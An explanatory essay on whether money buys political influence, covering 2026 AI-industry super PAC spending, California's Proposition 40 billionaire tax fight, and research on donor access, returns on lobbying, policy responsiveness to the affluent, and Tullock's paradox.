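Leading the Future's record looks much better, but many of its candidates held safe seats. A group that backs 40 certain winners and 8 certain losers will elect 40 of its 48 candidates even if its money has no effect. America PAC's record in 2026 had the opposite problem, because the group put most of its money into races Republicans were in danger of losing.

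Both networks spent heavily on one Democratic primary in Manhattan. Leading the Future's main target was Alex Bores, a state legislator and the architect of New York's AI safety law, the RAISE Act. He lost, even though Public First spent nearly twice as much supporting him as Leading the Future spent opposing him.

Leading the Future could claim to have kept an opponent out of Congress. But the winner, Micah Lasher, had co-sponsored the same law, according to Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail*, and supported a moratorium on building data centres. The group may have influenced who holds the seat without getting a different vote on AI.

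Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, an organisation that campaigns for AI safety, argues that the attacks helped Bores. By his account, Bores was polling in single digits before Leading the Future got involved, but he finished within a few thousand votes of winning. Voters may have supported him because the industry opposed him. However, Public First's $15 million could also explain his rise, and candidates often gain support during a campaign as voters learn their names.

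The race did clearly affect Leading the Future's own donors. Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, had given $25 million and planned to give the same again, but he withdrew after an outcry from employees. Ron Conway, the only Democratic donor the group had named, said he would not give again. Other candidates found they could campaign against the money. In Utah, Doug Fiefia attacked AI super PACs and won his race for the state senate.

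Leading the Future supported some winners who did not share its position. It spent over $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, who became governor-elect of Florida and endorsed state AI regulations that the group's funders opposed. Ben McAdams, a Utah Democrat and one of the candidates it helped most, called for federal "guardrails" on AI. The group can refuse to help them next time, but it can't sue them, and they may not have promised it anything.

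### California's billionaire tax

The strongest case for the power of big money in 2026 comes from California's vote on Proposition 40, a proposed one-time tax of 5 percent on the wealth of Californians worth more than $1 billion. A healthcare workers' union proposed the tax through a process that lets citizens put proposed laws, called propositions, directly to the voters. Most of the revenue would have gone to healthcare.

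Opponents of the Proposition 40 wealth tax paid for a campaign against it and put two rival measures, Propositions 41 and 42, on the same ballot. Even if Proposition 40 passed, the tax would not take effect if either rival received more votes. Proposition 41 would also set new conditions for state taxes. Proposition 42 would bar new state taxes on property other than real estate, including shares and retirement accounts, so it would also block future wealth taxes.

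Voters rejected Proposition 40 by 52.8 percent to 47.2 percent and also rejected Proposition 41. They approved Proposition 42 by about 51.3 percent to 48.7 percent in the count CBS News published when it projected the result.

Reports of the opponents' spending differ because they count different things. ABC News' *California voters reject measure to tax the wealth of billionaires* (2026) gives more than $333 million, the amount raised by a single committee, Building a Better California. Nearly a third of it came from Google co-founder Sergey Brin. Hong's *Silicon Valley’s richest outspent supporters more than 10 to one* (2026) gives $378.4 million, which covers wealthy opponents' contributions to the whole effort, including the campaigns for Propositions 41 and 42. Supporters of the tax raised $33.5 million.

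The Los Angeles Times' *Ballot measure spending tops $1 billion in California November election* (2026) gives a later and even higher count. It used filings up to 17 November and found that more than half a billion dollars had gone towards defeating the tax and passing the two rival measures. Some of the difference may come from late donations, and some from double counting. Building a Better California put $229 million into the campaigns for Propositions 41 and 42, so adding up every committee's income would count that money twice.

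The opponents used their money for more than persuading voters. The rival measures forced the union to spend most of its available funds on gathering signatures early in the year, according to Hindustan Times' *California voters pass ban on wealth taxes*. It then had little left to answer advertisements claiming that the tax was a step towards taxing ordinary people's retirement accounts. Billionaires supplied $159 million for Proposition 42, but firefighters' and police unions promoted it as a way to protect pensions, according to Yu, Hwang and Kuang's *California billionaires faced down a tax and won new protections* (2026).

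The tax's lead in the polls also shrank as spending rose, from seven points in late August to three in late September (45 percent to 42 percent), according to Formosa Deportiva's *The ultra-rich are spending one million dollars a day*. In the final result, the yes share was only about 2 points higher than in the September poll, while the no share was nearly 11 points higher. If the poll was accurate and few people switched sides, about five in six undecided voters voted no. But support for ballot measures often falls as election day approaches, so the advertising may not have caused all of this change.

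Governor Gavin Newsom, the state's largest teachers' union and Planned Parenthood's California affiliates also opposed the tax, and Newsom endorsed Proposition 42. Lorena Gonzalez, who leads the state's labour federation and supported the tax, told the Associated Press in a report carried by WFTV that such groups made it harder to pass than if billionaires had been the only opponents.

The same report contains some evidence that money mattered. In the same election, California voters indefinitely extended a higher tax on individual incomes above $371,000. Washington voters upheld a tax on household incomes above $1 million, and Colorado voters raised taxes on high incomes, after much cheaper campaigns. But those were taxes on income, and voters may have had separate worries about taxing assets, such as billionaires leaving the state.

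Proposition 40 would have passed if just under 3% of voters had switched from no to yes. Proposition 42 would have failed if between 1% and 2% had switched from yes to no. Advertising usually shifts fewer votes than this in Senate races, but it has more effect in races for lesser-known offices, and ballot measures resemble those races in that they carry no party label. The money could plausibly have decided the vote on Proposition 42. It would have needed a larger effect to decide the vote on Proposition 40, and Newsom's opposition might have been enough to defeat that measure without the spending.

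Proposition 41 may not be a useful comparison, even though it lost after the same committee stopped funding it in September, a decision Paviour reports in *Proposition 42 passes, creating new obstacle to future California wealth taxes*. The committee may have given up on it because it was already less popular. Proposition 42's promise to protect retirement savings was also easier to advertise than Proposition 41's new rules about state audits.

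Even a small effect could have justified the expense. Economists, including two who helped design the tax, estimated that it would raise at least $107 billion. Wealthy opponents spent $378.4 million, about 0.35 percent of that, so as a group they could expect to save more than they spent if their campaign raised the chance of defeating the tax by even half a percentage point. Only about 1 in 8 of the billionaires who faced the tax gave money to oppose it, according to the Los Angeles Times' *The millions spent by California billionaires against Prop. 40* (2026). Brin's $102 million was less than 1 percent of his estimated tax bill.

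The victory gave them only narrow power. Proposition 42 changes California's constitution, so the state's lawmakers can't override it, but voters can. The union has said it may propose another wealth tax in 2028, and it could write the new measure to repeal Proposition 42 as well.

### Does money block more easily than it passes?

Businesses and rich donors have often defeated ballot measures they disliked. David McCuan, a political scientist who studies such measures, thinks undecided voters tend to vote no, which would give opponents an advantage. In 2022 gambling companies and Native American tribes with casinos backed rival measures on gambling in California. The two campaigns cost $463 million, according to the Los Angeles Times' *A butter knife against a nuclear arsenal* (2026), and each side defeated the other's measure but failed to pass its own.

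One exception is a 2020 California measure that let Uber, Lyft and other companies keep treating their drivers as independent contractors. The companies spent about $200 million on it, and it passed easily. Proposition 42 is another exception, although it was meant to stop future taxes.

In *The Populist Paradox* (1999), the political scientist Elisabeth Gerber concluded that business groups were much better at blocking ballot measures than at passing them. But in a 2006 study of television advertising on California ballot measures, Thomas Stratmann found that advertising in favour of a measure had at least as much effect as advertising against it.

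Earlier studies may have underestimated the effect of supporters' spending because supporters, like incumbents, spend most when they are at risk of losing. If Stratmann is right, a dollar spent on winning yes votes can be about as effective as a dollar spent on winning no votes.

Whatever effect advertising has on voters, blocking a bill can still be easier than passing one, because a donor who opposes it needs to stop it at only one stage. A bill in the US Congress has to pass the House and usually needs 60 of the 100 votes in the Senate, and the president can then veto it. Leading the Future's spokesman, Jesse Hunt, made the point about the Senate after the 2026 elections, when voters had just sent several supporters of stricter AI rules to Congress.

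## Does money change what officials decide?

A donor who has helped elect a senator still has to get something from her. The Public Affairs Council, a trade body for people who work in corporate politics, doubts that donations often achieve this. In an article on its website, it points out that the money must get the donor a hearing, the hearing must change what the senator does, and her actions must change policy in the donor's favour. A company's political committee may give a candidate only $10,000 per election cycle, which is a small sum to achieve all this.

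Research partly supports the council's claim, though the council has an interest in making it. Experiments provide good evidence that donors get a better hearing from officials, but the evidence that contributions change decisions is much weaker. Lobbying can pay extremely well when a lot of money depends on one provision of a tax law, yet the better-funded side of a dispute in Washington loses about as often as it wins.

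### Donors get better meetings

In the summer of 2013, CREDO Action, a liberal American campaign group, was seeking support in Congress for a bill to ban a chemical. It asked 191 members of the House, all from the same party, to meet about a dozen of its supporters in their districts. All of these supporters had donated to political campaigns, but the group told only a randomly chosen third of the offices. Its emails to those offices called the supporters "local campaign donors", while its emails to the other offices called them "local constituents".

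Kalla and Broockman (2016), in *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials*, compared the meetings that the two groups of offices offered.

| Most senior person offered | Offices told "constituents" (127) | Offices told "donors" (64) |
|---|---|---|
| Member of Congress | 2.4% | 7.8% |
| Member or chief of staff | 2.4% | 12.5% |
| Any senior official, including the legislative director | 5.5% | 18.8% |
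| Anyone at all | 43.3% | 48.4% |

Calling the visitors "donors" had little effect on whether they got a meeting, but a large effect on whom they met. Eight of the 64 offices that knew about the donations offered a meeting with the member or the chief of staff, compared with three of the other 127. A gap that wide would arise by chance less than one time in a hundred, but because the numbers are small, the true effect could be much smaller or larger than the fivefold difference in the table.

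Staff could not tell from the emails whether the visitors had given to the member they were asking to meet. Some offices may have assumed they had, and others may have hoped for a future donation or wanted to stop the visitors from funding an opponent. In a later summary, Kalla and Broockman suggest that big donors must get a hearing much more easily, since these visitors were ordinary people the staff had never heard of. That seems likely, though the experiment did not test it.

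The experiment measured access and provides almost no evidence about decisions. Only nine members sponsored the bill during the study, in equal proportions from the two groups, and several members whose offices never answered the emails eventually sponsored it. Congress never voted on the bill.

### Do companies profit when their candidates win?

Researchers have often compared legislators' votes with the donations they received, but a review by Stephen Ansolabehere and two colleagues found most of this work inconclusive or contrary to the idea that money buys votes. Such comparisons can overstate or understate the effect of donations. If an oil company gives to senators who already favor drilling, its donations will appear to have won votes it would have gotten anyway. If it gives only to undecided senators, its donations may win votes and still appear to have no effect, because those senators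 vote for drilling less often than the committed supporters who received nothing.

Anthony Fowler, Haritz Garro and Jörg Spenkuch looked at share prices instead. If officials repay their donors, investors should expect a company that backed a narrow winner to earn more, and its shares should rise relative to those of a similar company that backed a narrow loser. Their study, which they describe in a brief for the Cato Institute, covered nearly 19,000 elections and nearly 3,000 companies over three decades.

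Kellogg Insight's *When Corporations Donate to Candidates, Are They Buying Influence* (2017) reports that when a candidate a company had donated to won, the win raised the company's share price by an average of 0.05 percent, too little to distinguish from no effect. The researchers could rule out an average gain of more than 0.3 percent of the company's value. They also found no detectable effect in separate analyses of races for governor, races for the Senate, and elections after the Supreme Court's 2010 *Citizens United* ruling, which freed companies to spend without limit on elections.

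Even a ceiling of 0.3 percent is large relative to what companies give. The median company in the data was worth about $1 billion and gave $3,750 per election cycle, so 0.3 percent of its value is about $3 million, or 800 times its donations. The study therefore shows that one friendly official does not transform a company's prospects, but the donation may still have been a good, if very small, investment, as Spenkuch grants.

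Looking only at close races also leaves out the most powerful legislators, such as the chair of a tax-writing committee who is certain to be re-elected. The researchers therefore used betting odds from 119 Senate races to test whether a company's shares rose as its candidate's chances improved, and again found no effect. But that method also works only when there is some doubt about who will win, so it provides little evidence about the safest incumbents.

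The CREDO experiment helps show another weakness in the design. If officials welcome anyone known to give money, a company that backed the loser may do almost as well with the winner, especially if it donates to her after the election. Shares in companies that backed the winner and the loser would then perform about equally well, even if donations influenced officials' decisions.

In *Valuing Changes in Political Networks*, Akey (2012) studied close special elections, which fill vacant seats in Congress, and found much larger gains. He estimated that backing the winner instead of the loser was worth between 1.7 and 6.8 percent of a company's equity. Special elections usually happen when little else is going on in politics, which makes investors' reactions to them easier to see. But there are few of them, so a handful of unusual races could have produced the result. The larger study deserves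 more weight as a guide to the average donation.

*Campaign Finance Regulations and the Return on Investment from Contributions* also supports the sceptics. It examines regulatory decisions that immediately affected hundreds of millions of dollars in corporate giving, and reports no apparent change in the share prices of the companies involved. If those donations had been earning large political favours, the decisions should have moved share prices.

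Investors seem to have cared about lobbying. When Congress tightened the rules on lobbyists in 2007, shares in companies that lobbied heavily fell 0.7 percent over three days and 1.4 percent over 21 days, relative to their usual pattern, according to the Center for Growth and Opportunity's *How Does Lobbying Regulations Affect the Stock Prices of Firms That Lobby*. The three-day figure is more reliable because other news had less time to affect prices.

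### A tax holiday that paid $220 for every dollar

One of the most quoted numbers in this field is an estimate of the return on lobbying for a 2004 tax break. Congress temporarily let American multinationals pay at most 5.25 percent tax, instead of the usual 35, on profits they brought home from abroad. *Measuring Rates of Return for Lobbying Expenditures* (Alexander, Mazza and Scholz, 2009) used the companies' audited accounts to calculate their tax savings and compared these with their lobbying spending.

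The return on lobbying can rarely be measured, because tax returns are confidential. Perry (2009), in *$283M Lobbying Cost; $62B Benefit; ROI = 22,000%*, quotes three researchers who said that one tax break gave them a unique opportunity to measure it. The companies that lobbied for the tax break spent about $283 million and saved more than $62 billion, or over $220 for every dollar spent. The drug company Eli Lilly reported spending $8.52 million and saved more than $2 billion, according to The Christian Science Monitor (2009).

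The calculation attributes the entire saving to lobbying, which assumes Congress would never have passed the tax break without it. Nobody knows how likely Congress was to pass it anyway, so the table shows what each dollar spent on lobbying was worth under different assumptions about that likelihood.

| Increase in the chance of passage due to lobbying | Expected tax saving per dollar spent |
|---|---|
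| 100 percentage points | $220 |
| 10 points | $22 |
| 1 point | $2.20 |
| 0.45 points | about $1 |

It would therefore have made sense for the companies to lobby even if they thought it would raise the chance of passage by only half a percentage point. The huge return shows how much was at stake, but lobbyists may still have had very little power.

Companies that had not lobbied got the tax break too. The 93 that had lobbied brought home $208 billion of the $298 billion in the data. The others brought home the remaining $90 billion and saved about $27 billion in tax without paying for any of the lobbying. A company deciding whether to join the campaign should have considered that its own money would probably add little to everyone else's.

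The figure also comes from a campaign that succeeded. If a hundred industries each spent $1 million lobbying for a tax break and only one got it, worth $220 million, the winner's return would be 22,000 percent, but the group would get back only $2.20 per dollar spent. With 250 industries and one winner, the group would lose money. Mazza told The Christian Science Monitor that nobody knows whether the return on the tax holiday was typical, and WFIT (2012) reported that some companies probably lose money on lobbying.

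### Small chances of very large gains

To find the return on a typical lobbying dollar, a researcher has to count the failures as well as the successes. Kang (2015), in *Policy Influence and Private Returns from Lobbying in the Energy Sector*, tracked 538 energy proposals that Congress considered in 2007 and 2008, following each from bill to bill because Congress often moves provisions between bills. For example, an extension of a solar tax credit failed in an energy bill and then became law in the bank bailout. Only 45 of the proposals passed, and more than 70 percent never reached the floor of either chamber.

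Kang estimated that lobbying changed a proposal's chance of becoming law by an average of 0.05 percentage points. A group lobbying alone would have to spend at least $3 million to move the chance by 1.2 points. Opponents' lobbying cancelled about a fifth of the direct effect. The estimated average return was still high, between 137 and 152 percent, because the average proposal was worth more than $500 million to a group that cared about it. A 1.2-point change in the chance of gaining or losing $500 million is worth $6 million, twice the $3 million cost.

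These estimates depend on a model of how companies behave. Companies disclose their total lobbying spending, but not how they divide it between proposals. Kang worked out the division by assuming that each group spends on a proposal until another dollar would bring in exactly one dollar. Under that assumption, the average return can be high even though the last dollar only covers its cost, so a newcomer with a fortune could not expect to earn 137 percent by adding to what the oil companies already spend. Her results also can't be used to test whether companies lobby sensibly, because the model assumes they do.

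Kang's estimates leave out anything lobbyists did before a proposal was introduced. In an article for the London School of Economics, *Lobbying can have a small effect on policy enactment*, she warns that banning lobbying might change policy more than her estimates imply. Companies may shape the proposals Congress discusses, and their presence in Washington may deter legislators from proposing others.

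### What lobbyists sell

Lobbyists say that clients hire them for their knowledge of policy. *Revolving Door Lobbyists* (Blanes i Vidal, Draca and Fons-Rosen, 2010) tested this claim by studying lobbyists who had once worked for a member of Congress. A lobbyist's knowledge of policy doesn't change when her former boss retires, so if clients pay for knowledge, the total revenue from her contracts should stay the same.

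Lobbyists who had worked for a senator brought in 24 percent less revenue on average after that senator left office, a loss of about $182,000 a year for the median lobbyist. The drop came within six months and lasted. Blanes i Vidal and colleagues compared these lobbyists with others whose former employers were still in office and belonged to the same party and chamber, so a general loss of business for one party's lobbyists would not explain it. The loss was substantial for lobbyists connected to the Senate's finance and appropriations committees or the House's tax-writing committee. The researchers detected no loss among lobbyists whose former employers sat on none of these committees.

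Bertrand, Bombardini and Trebbi (2014), in *Is It Whom You Know or What You Know*, found a similar pattern in records covering about 37,000 lobbyists. They treated lobbyists as connected to a politician if they had donated to his campaigns. When a legislator moved from a health committee to a defence committee, the lobbyists connected to him tended to start working on defence too. Lobbyists who followed a legislator to a new subject can't have had much expertise in it at first.

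Expertise still mattered. Politicians dealt mostly with lobbyists from their own party, but the ones they met from the other party were more likely to be specialists, which suggests that legislators sometimes wanted information enough to accept it from an opponent. Clients paid extra for both specialists and connected lobbyists, though the premium for connections was more consistent. Lobbyists associated with a party earned more when it was in power, but specialists did not earn more when Congress took up their subject.

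These studies show that clients pay mostly for a hearing with someone influential. The fees don't show whether the hearing changes a decision, because they would be the same if a senator listened and then voted as she had always intended. Clients who pay extra for a connected lobbyist presumably expect to benefit, but they can be wrong.

### Who won on 98 issues

For *Lobbying and Policy Change* (2009), Baumgartner, Berry and colleagues randomly selected 98 issues that lobbyists were working on in Washington and followed them from 1999 to 2002. Random selection matters because newspapers and case studies concentrate on scandals and dramatic successes. The researchers found 214 "sides", each a collection of groups and officials who wanted the same outcome. They added up each side's resources, including budgets, staff, hired lobbyists and campaign donations, according to AlterNet's *In-Depth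 Study Shows that the Primary Effect of Lobbyists Is to Block*.

About 60 percent of the lobbying campaigns failed to change policy, and resources accounted for less than 5 percent of the difference between success and failure, according to the publisher's description on Chicago Reference. The side with more lobbyists, donations and money won only half the time, UNC Endeavors, a university magazine, reported. Having government officials actively working for the cause was a better predictor of success.

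Comparing the spending of winners and losers can miss money's effect, partly because rich companies often fight other rich companies, and one side has to lose however much they both spend. Groups may also spend most when they are in trouble, as incumbents do in elections. A group that wins half its fights might have won only a third without the extra money, and the comparison wouldn't show that difference.

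Baumgartner does not conclude that money is harmless. In Pacific Standard's *K Street and the Status Quo*, he says that existing law already favours the wealthy: "If they really wanted something, they probably already have it." If he is right, a study of four years of lobbying would find few new victories for the rich, because they and their predecessors won the important ones long ago.

Money may also determine which issues are contested. According to a review of the book for the Cato Institute, these researchers believe that having money doesn't bring victory but does ensure a part in the debate, while issues that matter to the poor are missing from the agenda. A sample of issues that already have lobbyists can't show what would have happened to issues that nobody could afford to raise.

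### Does policy follow the opinions of the rich?

For *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014), Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page collected 1,779 survey questions from 1981 to 2002 that asked Americans whether they favoured a particular change in national policy, then checked whether the government made the change within four years. For each question, they estimated support among people in the middle of the income distribution and among people at the 90th percentile, who earn more than nine-tenths of the population. They also recorded the positions of major interest groups.

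Gilens and Page used a statistical model to estimate how much each group's opinions affected policy while holding the other groups' opinions constant. Affluent people and interest groups each had a substantial effect, but middle-income people had almost none. Middle-income opinion seemed to matter when considered alone because middle-income and affluent people usually wanted the same things. The government adopted a change about 18 percent of the time when a fifth of affluent people supported it, and about 45 percent of the time when four-fifths did.

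Newspapers reported that the United States was an oligarchy, and other political scientists objected. Omar Bashir (2015) argued that the method was prone to greatly underestimating the influence of middle-income Americans. When two groups' opinions are this similar, small measurement errors can cause the model to attribute one group's influence to the other. He also pointed out that the model explained only about 7 percent of the variation in outcomes.

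In *When Do the Rich Win?* (2017), J. Alexander Branham, Stuart Soroka and Christopher Wlezien reexamined the same questions. Majorities of middle-income and affluent people agreed on about 90 percent of them. On the 185 questions where they disagreed, the affluent got their way 53 percent of the time and middle-income people 47 percent.

Gilens and Page replied that when policy matches what the middle class wants, that is no evidence that the middle class influenced it. The middle class may get its way only because the affluent want the same thing. They also objected to counting only whether a majority supports a policy, because this treats 51 percent support the same as 90 percent and discards most of the information in the surveys.

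The reply is right about influence, but it does not show that people with middle incomes have almost none. That claim depends on separating their influence from that of the affluent, with whom they seldom disagree, and 185 disagreements are too few to do this precisely. The affluent got their way in 53 percent of those cases, which is consistent with their having no advantage and also with an underlying win rate of 60 percent.

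Neither side's figures show that money is the cause. A household at the 90th percentile is comfortable but can't fund a super PAC. Its members may get their way because they vote more often, or because most officials have similar incomes and education and see the world as they do. In *Not Just Money* (2021), Lea Elsässer, Svenja Hense and Armin Schäfer found that policy in Germany also followed the preferences of better-off citizens more closely, although German campaigns depend much less on private donations. Wouter Schakel found a similar bias in the Netherlands. In *The Rich Have a Slight Edge*, Mikael Persson and Anders Sundell compared a larger number of European countries and found that the rich had a small advantage.

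If policy favours the better-off even where private money plays a smaller part, at least some of the American gap probably has other causes. We also can't learn about billionaires from these surveys, because there are far too few of them to appear in an ordinary poll.

The Sunlight Foundation's *How the Lobbying Top Tier explains an influence paradox* (2014) tries to reconcile Gilens's work with the study of 98 issues. It argues that a small number of long-established groups often get what they want, while the total spending on opposing sides of an issue largely cancels out. If so, a rich newcomer could match the established groups' budgets but would still lack the relationships they have built over decades.

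### Why it is easier to stop a law

In Gilens and Page's data, policy changes that the affluent opposed rarely succeeded, but even changes that four-fifths of them wanted failed more often than not. Similarly, when 80 percent of all Americans wanted a change, they got it only about 43 percent of the time.

The American system favours existing law, whoever defends it, because opponents of a bill need to stop it at only one stage. *Does Money Buy Power* (Leech, Baumgartner and colleagues, 2007) describes a popular, well-funded campaign to repeal a tax. The campaign succeeded in the House but stalled in the Senate.

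A study of the 2009 climate bill, the American Clean Energy and Security Act, also found that opponents had an advantage. It used lobbying records to estimate how each company's efforts affected the bill's chances. Companies that expected to lose money from the bill lobbied significantly more effectively than those that expected to gain, according to Big Think's *Study quantifies the effects of political lobbying on climate policy*. The bill passed the House but never came to a vote in the Senate. The study covered only one bill, and the bill's opponents may have had better arguments or more employees in the right states.

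Money also seems to have more influence on issues that get little public attention. The evidence is indirect, because researchers have mostly used different methods to study prominent and obscure issues. Lobbyists' connections were most valuable on committees that write tax law and allocate spending, where a sentence that means nothing to most voters can be worth millions to a company. Research on the two tax-writing committees, reported by WFDD, found that lobbying and donations worked together over a long period. The same report suggested that lobbyists have the most influence while legislators are drafting a bill, and that studies of final votes would therefore miss that influence.

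Legislators drafting a technical provision may also welcome lobbyists' help. Bertrand and colleagues cite a 2009 news report that lobbyists for the biotechnology company Genentech had written all or part of the statements more than a dozen House members made about healthcare reform. The members may well have fully agreed with the statements, but they had neither the time nor the expertise to write them themselves.

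Elections matter more than money on the most visible questions, such as whether to extend health insurance to 32 million people. Pacific Standard reports that large reforms in the United States have far more often followed a change of president than a surge in donations or lobbying. A rich person who wants a reform on that scale would probably have to change who governs, and the records of Musk, Bloomberg and Steyer suggest that money does not do this reliably. Someone who only wants to keep a clause in the tax code has a much better chance.

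## Why is so little spent when so much is at stake?

A clause in the tax code can be worth billions of dollars to the companies it covers, yet companies spend very little to get one. The economist Gordon Tullock drew attention to this in *The Purchase of Politicians* (1972). American campaigns then cost about $200 million, while federal spending and regulation put hundreds of billions at stake. If donors were buying favours that cheaply, other buyers should have bid up the price. Economists call this Tullock's puzzle, or the Tullock paradox.

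How much political influence a very large fortune could buy depends on why influence is cheap. A rich newcomer could buy a lot of it if it is cheap because few people try to buy it, but would waste most of the money if it is cheap because politicians have little to sell. Studies of votes in Congress fit the second explanation better, but they provide little evidence about favours that never come to a vote.

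### What a contest should cost

Economists call a gain from a government favour a rent, and they call spending to obtain one rent seeking. In *Efficient Rent Seeking* (1980), Tullock modelled it as a kind of lottery. Each contender spends what it likes, nobody gets a refund, and a contender's chance of winning equals its share of the total spending. In *The theory of contests*, Corchón applies this rule to two political parties, so that a party with 60 percent of the advertising has a 60 percent chance of taking office.

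Suppose two companies want a licence worth $100 million. If one spends x million dollars and the other spends y, the first can expect a profit of

100 × x/(x + y) − x

Each extra dollar improves its chance by less than the one before. The company should stop when one more dollar would add exactly a dollar to its expected winnings. Hillman and Ursprung (2016), in *Where are the Rent Seekers?*, give the general result. When n equal contenders compete for a prize worth V, each spends

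V × (n − 1)/n²

| Contenders for $100 million | Each spends | All spend together | Each one's chance | Each one's expected profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $25 million | $50 million | 50% | $25 million |
| 10 | $9 million | $90 million | 10% | $1 million |
| 100 | $0.99 million | $99 million | 1% | $10,000 |

With two companies, neither can do better by changing its own spending. If one raised its spending to $36 million, its chance would rise to 59 percent, but its expected profit would fall from $25 million to $23 million. Its expected profit would also fall to $23 million if it cut its spending to $16 million. As more companies join, their combined spending approaches the value of the prize. According to *The incidence of overdissipation in rent seeking contests*, the legal scholar Richard Posner argued in 1975 that combined spending would equal the prize, because any profit left over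 would attract another contender.

In Tullock's model, each of two contenders would spend $250 for every $1,000 at stake. Real spending is far lower. *Why is There so Little Money in U.S. Politics?* (Ansolabehere, de Figueiredo and Snyder, 2003) compared several industries' political donations with what those industries received from the government.

| Favour | Industry's donations | Value of the favour | Donations per $1,000 |
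|---|---|---|---|
| Defence contracts, 2000 | $13.2 million | $134 billion | $0.10 |
| Energy subsidies, 1999 (donations from oil and gas, 2000) | $33.6 million | $1.7 billion | $20 |
| Crop loans and price supports, 2000 | $3.3 million | $22.1 billion | $0.15 |
| Dairy price supports, 2002 (donations from 2000) | $1.3 million | almost $1 billion | $1.30 |
| Sugar programme, five years from 1985 | $192,000 | more than $5 billion | $0.04 |

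The table exaggerates the gap. A company that wins a defence contract still has to build the aircraft, so it gains only the profit, not the whole payment. The donation figures also exclude lobbying, on which interest groups spent about $3 billion in 1997 and 1998, ten times what their committees gave to campaigns. But even if every industry in the table spent ten times its donations on lobbying, only oil and gas would exceed $15 per $1,000.

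Campaign spending has grown since then but is still small relative to federal spending. Total campaign spending in 2000 was about $3 billion, or 0.15 percent of that year's federal spending. *Unobserved Contributions and Political Influence* (Battaglini, Leone Sciabolazza and colleagues, 2024) puts a recent election cycle at roughly $22 billion, which is still less than half a percent of a year's federal spending.

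### Giving as a form of participation

Ansolabehere and colleagues argue that most donors are not trying to buy anything. Of the $3 billion raised for the 2000 elections, about $2.4 billion came from individuals. Some 21 million people gave an average of about $115 each, and hardly any can have expected a private favour in return. Ansolabehere and colleagues compare this with giving to charity or public radio. People give because they care about the cause, enjoy taking part or were asked by a friend.

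Legal limits can't explain the small sums. A company's political committee could give a candidate $10,000 per election cycle, but the average gift was $1,700 and only 4 percent of gifts were at or near the limit. Two-fifths of the 500 largest American companies had no committee at all. If every active business and union committee had given the maximum to every House and Senate incumbent seeking re-election, they would have given about $10 billion, forty times the actual total.

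Donations should rise with people's incomes if they are a kind of personal spending, and with government budgets if they are investments in favours. Ansolabehere and colleagues tested this on elections for state governor between 1976 and 2000. Campaign spending grew roughly in line with personal income, and once they took income into account, the size of the state's budget made no difference. They also looked at 94 top executives of large corporations, who gave an average of $7,500 over two years when the law allowed $25,000 a year. That was about 0.05 percent of their pay, close to the 0.04 percent of national income that the whole country spent on campaigns.

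They then asked whether interest groups' donations changed votes. In nearly 40 published articles on voting in Congress, about three-quarters of the estimates showed either no significant effect or that legislators who received more supported the donor less. Many of these articles did not properly separate the effect of money from donors' habit of giving to legislators who already agreed with them.

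Ansolabehere and colleagues therefore ran their own test of whether donations changed votes in the House from 1978 to 1994. They measured votes using the scores out of 100 that the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, gives members for voting its way. In the simplest version of the test, an extra $60,000 from corporate committees changed a member's score by at most 2 points, while replacing a Democrat with a Republican changed it by more than 30. When they compared only the same member's donations and votes over time, the effect of money disappeared.

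That last comparison could miss some influence. If a member takes the same sum from an industry every cycle and always votes in its favor, neither the money nor the votes change, so the method can't detect any effect.

Small donors may also protect politicians from large ones. In safe House seats, 48 percent of campaign money came from individuals and 46 percent from committees. In the closest races, individuals supplied 60 percent and committees 31 percent. A candidate who suddenly needed more money could get most of it from ordinary supporters, so an interest group had little leverage if it threatened to withhold its donation.

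This argument has weakened since the *Citizens United* ruling led to super PACs. A candidate can easily replace a $1,700 gift, but replacing Elon Musk's $212 million in Texas would take nearly two million donors giving $115 each. Donors like Musk may still give mainly because they care about politics, but politicians now have more reason to fear losing such large donations.

### Why the next dollar may buy little

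Tullock's model can also produce very low spending if money has little effect on who wins. A more general version raises each contender's spending to a power, r, before working out the shares. With r = 1, the contest is the lottery described above. With r = 0.01, each company would spend just $250,000, because doubling its spending against an equal opponent would raise its chance of getting the $100 million licence only from 50 percent to about 50.2 percent.

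Each company would spend $250,000 for $50 million in expected winnings, an average return of $200 per dollar. But the last dollar would only just pay for itself, and each company would have had the same 50 percent chance if neither had spent anything. Much of Tullock's puzzle may come from mistaking a huge average return for the return on one more dollar. Ansolabehere later called the return on lobbying "modest, at best", according to Cato Unbound's *Empirical Assumptions about Rents*.

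Another explanation is that politicians undercut each other. A buyer who needs a majority can choose among hundreds of legislators, so a legislator who asks too much loses the sale. Thomas Stratmann's study of the 1985 sugar vote seems to fit this explanation. He estimated that a $3,000 donation made a yes vote almost certain. He also estimated that without the industry's donations, the House would have rejected the subsidy by 210 votes to 203 instead of approving it by 267 to 146.

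However, if $3,000 could really buy a vote, food companies, which pay more for sugar because of the programme, could have bought votes too. To reverse the result, they needed 61 members to switch, which would have cost $183,000. They may have overlooked this opportunity, but more probably many of the members who took the sugar industry's money supported the subsidy for other reasons, such as having sugar growers in their districts.

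Political promises are also hard to enforce, which lowers what a buyer should pay. If a vote is worth $1 million to a company and the legislator keeps such promises one time in four, the company should pay no more than $250,000. The law professor Francesco Parisi argues in Cato Unbound that hidden costs like this make favours more expensive than they look. But broken promises alone can't explain the sugar figures, because legislators would have to break nearly all of them. Buyers can also reduce this risk by dealing with the same officials for years, so that an official who breaks a promise loses the next payment.

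### Free riders and empty buses

Most favours benefit a whole industry, including companies that did nothing to get them. Suppose two industries of 100 companies each are fighting over a rule worth $100 million to whichever side wins. Each company stands to gain only $1 million, and if it decides alone what to contribute, it will ignore the benefit to the other 99. By Hillman and Ursprung's calculation, the two industries will together spend $500,000, compared with the $50 million that two single companies would spend on the same prize.

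Trade associations exist partly to prevent free riding, and an industry with a few large companies can do this more easily than one with thousands of small ones. Even so, free riding seems to be common. Many companies got the 2004 tax holiday without lobbying for it, and most of the billionaires who faced California's wealth tax gave nothing to oppose it. Free riding would not hold back a single owner who expected to collect the whole gain.

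Tullock's favourite explanation was that voters punish favours they can see. If a city gave its bus drivers a large bonus, taxpayers would object, so it might instead subsidise routes that hardly anyone uses and hire more drivers to run them. If this cost taxpayers $10 million but was worth only $3 million to the drivers, they would have reason to spend only what a $3 million prize justified, although anyone reading the city's budget would think $10 million was at stake.

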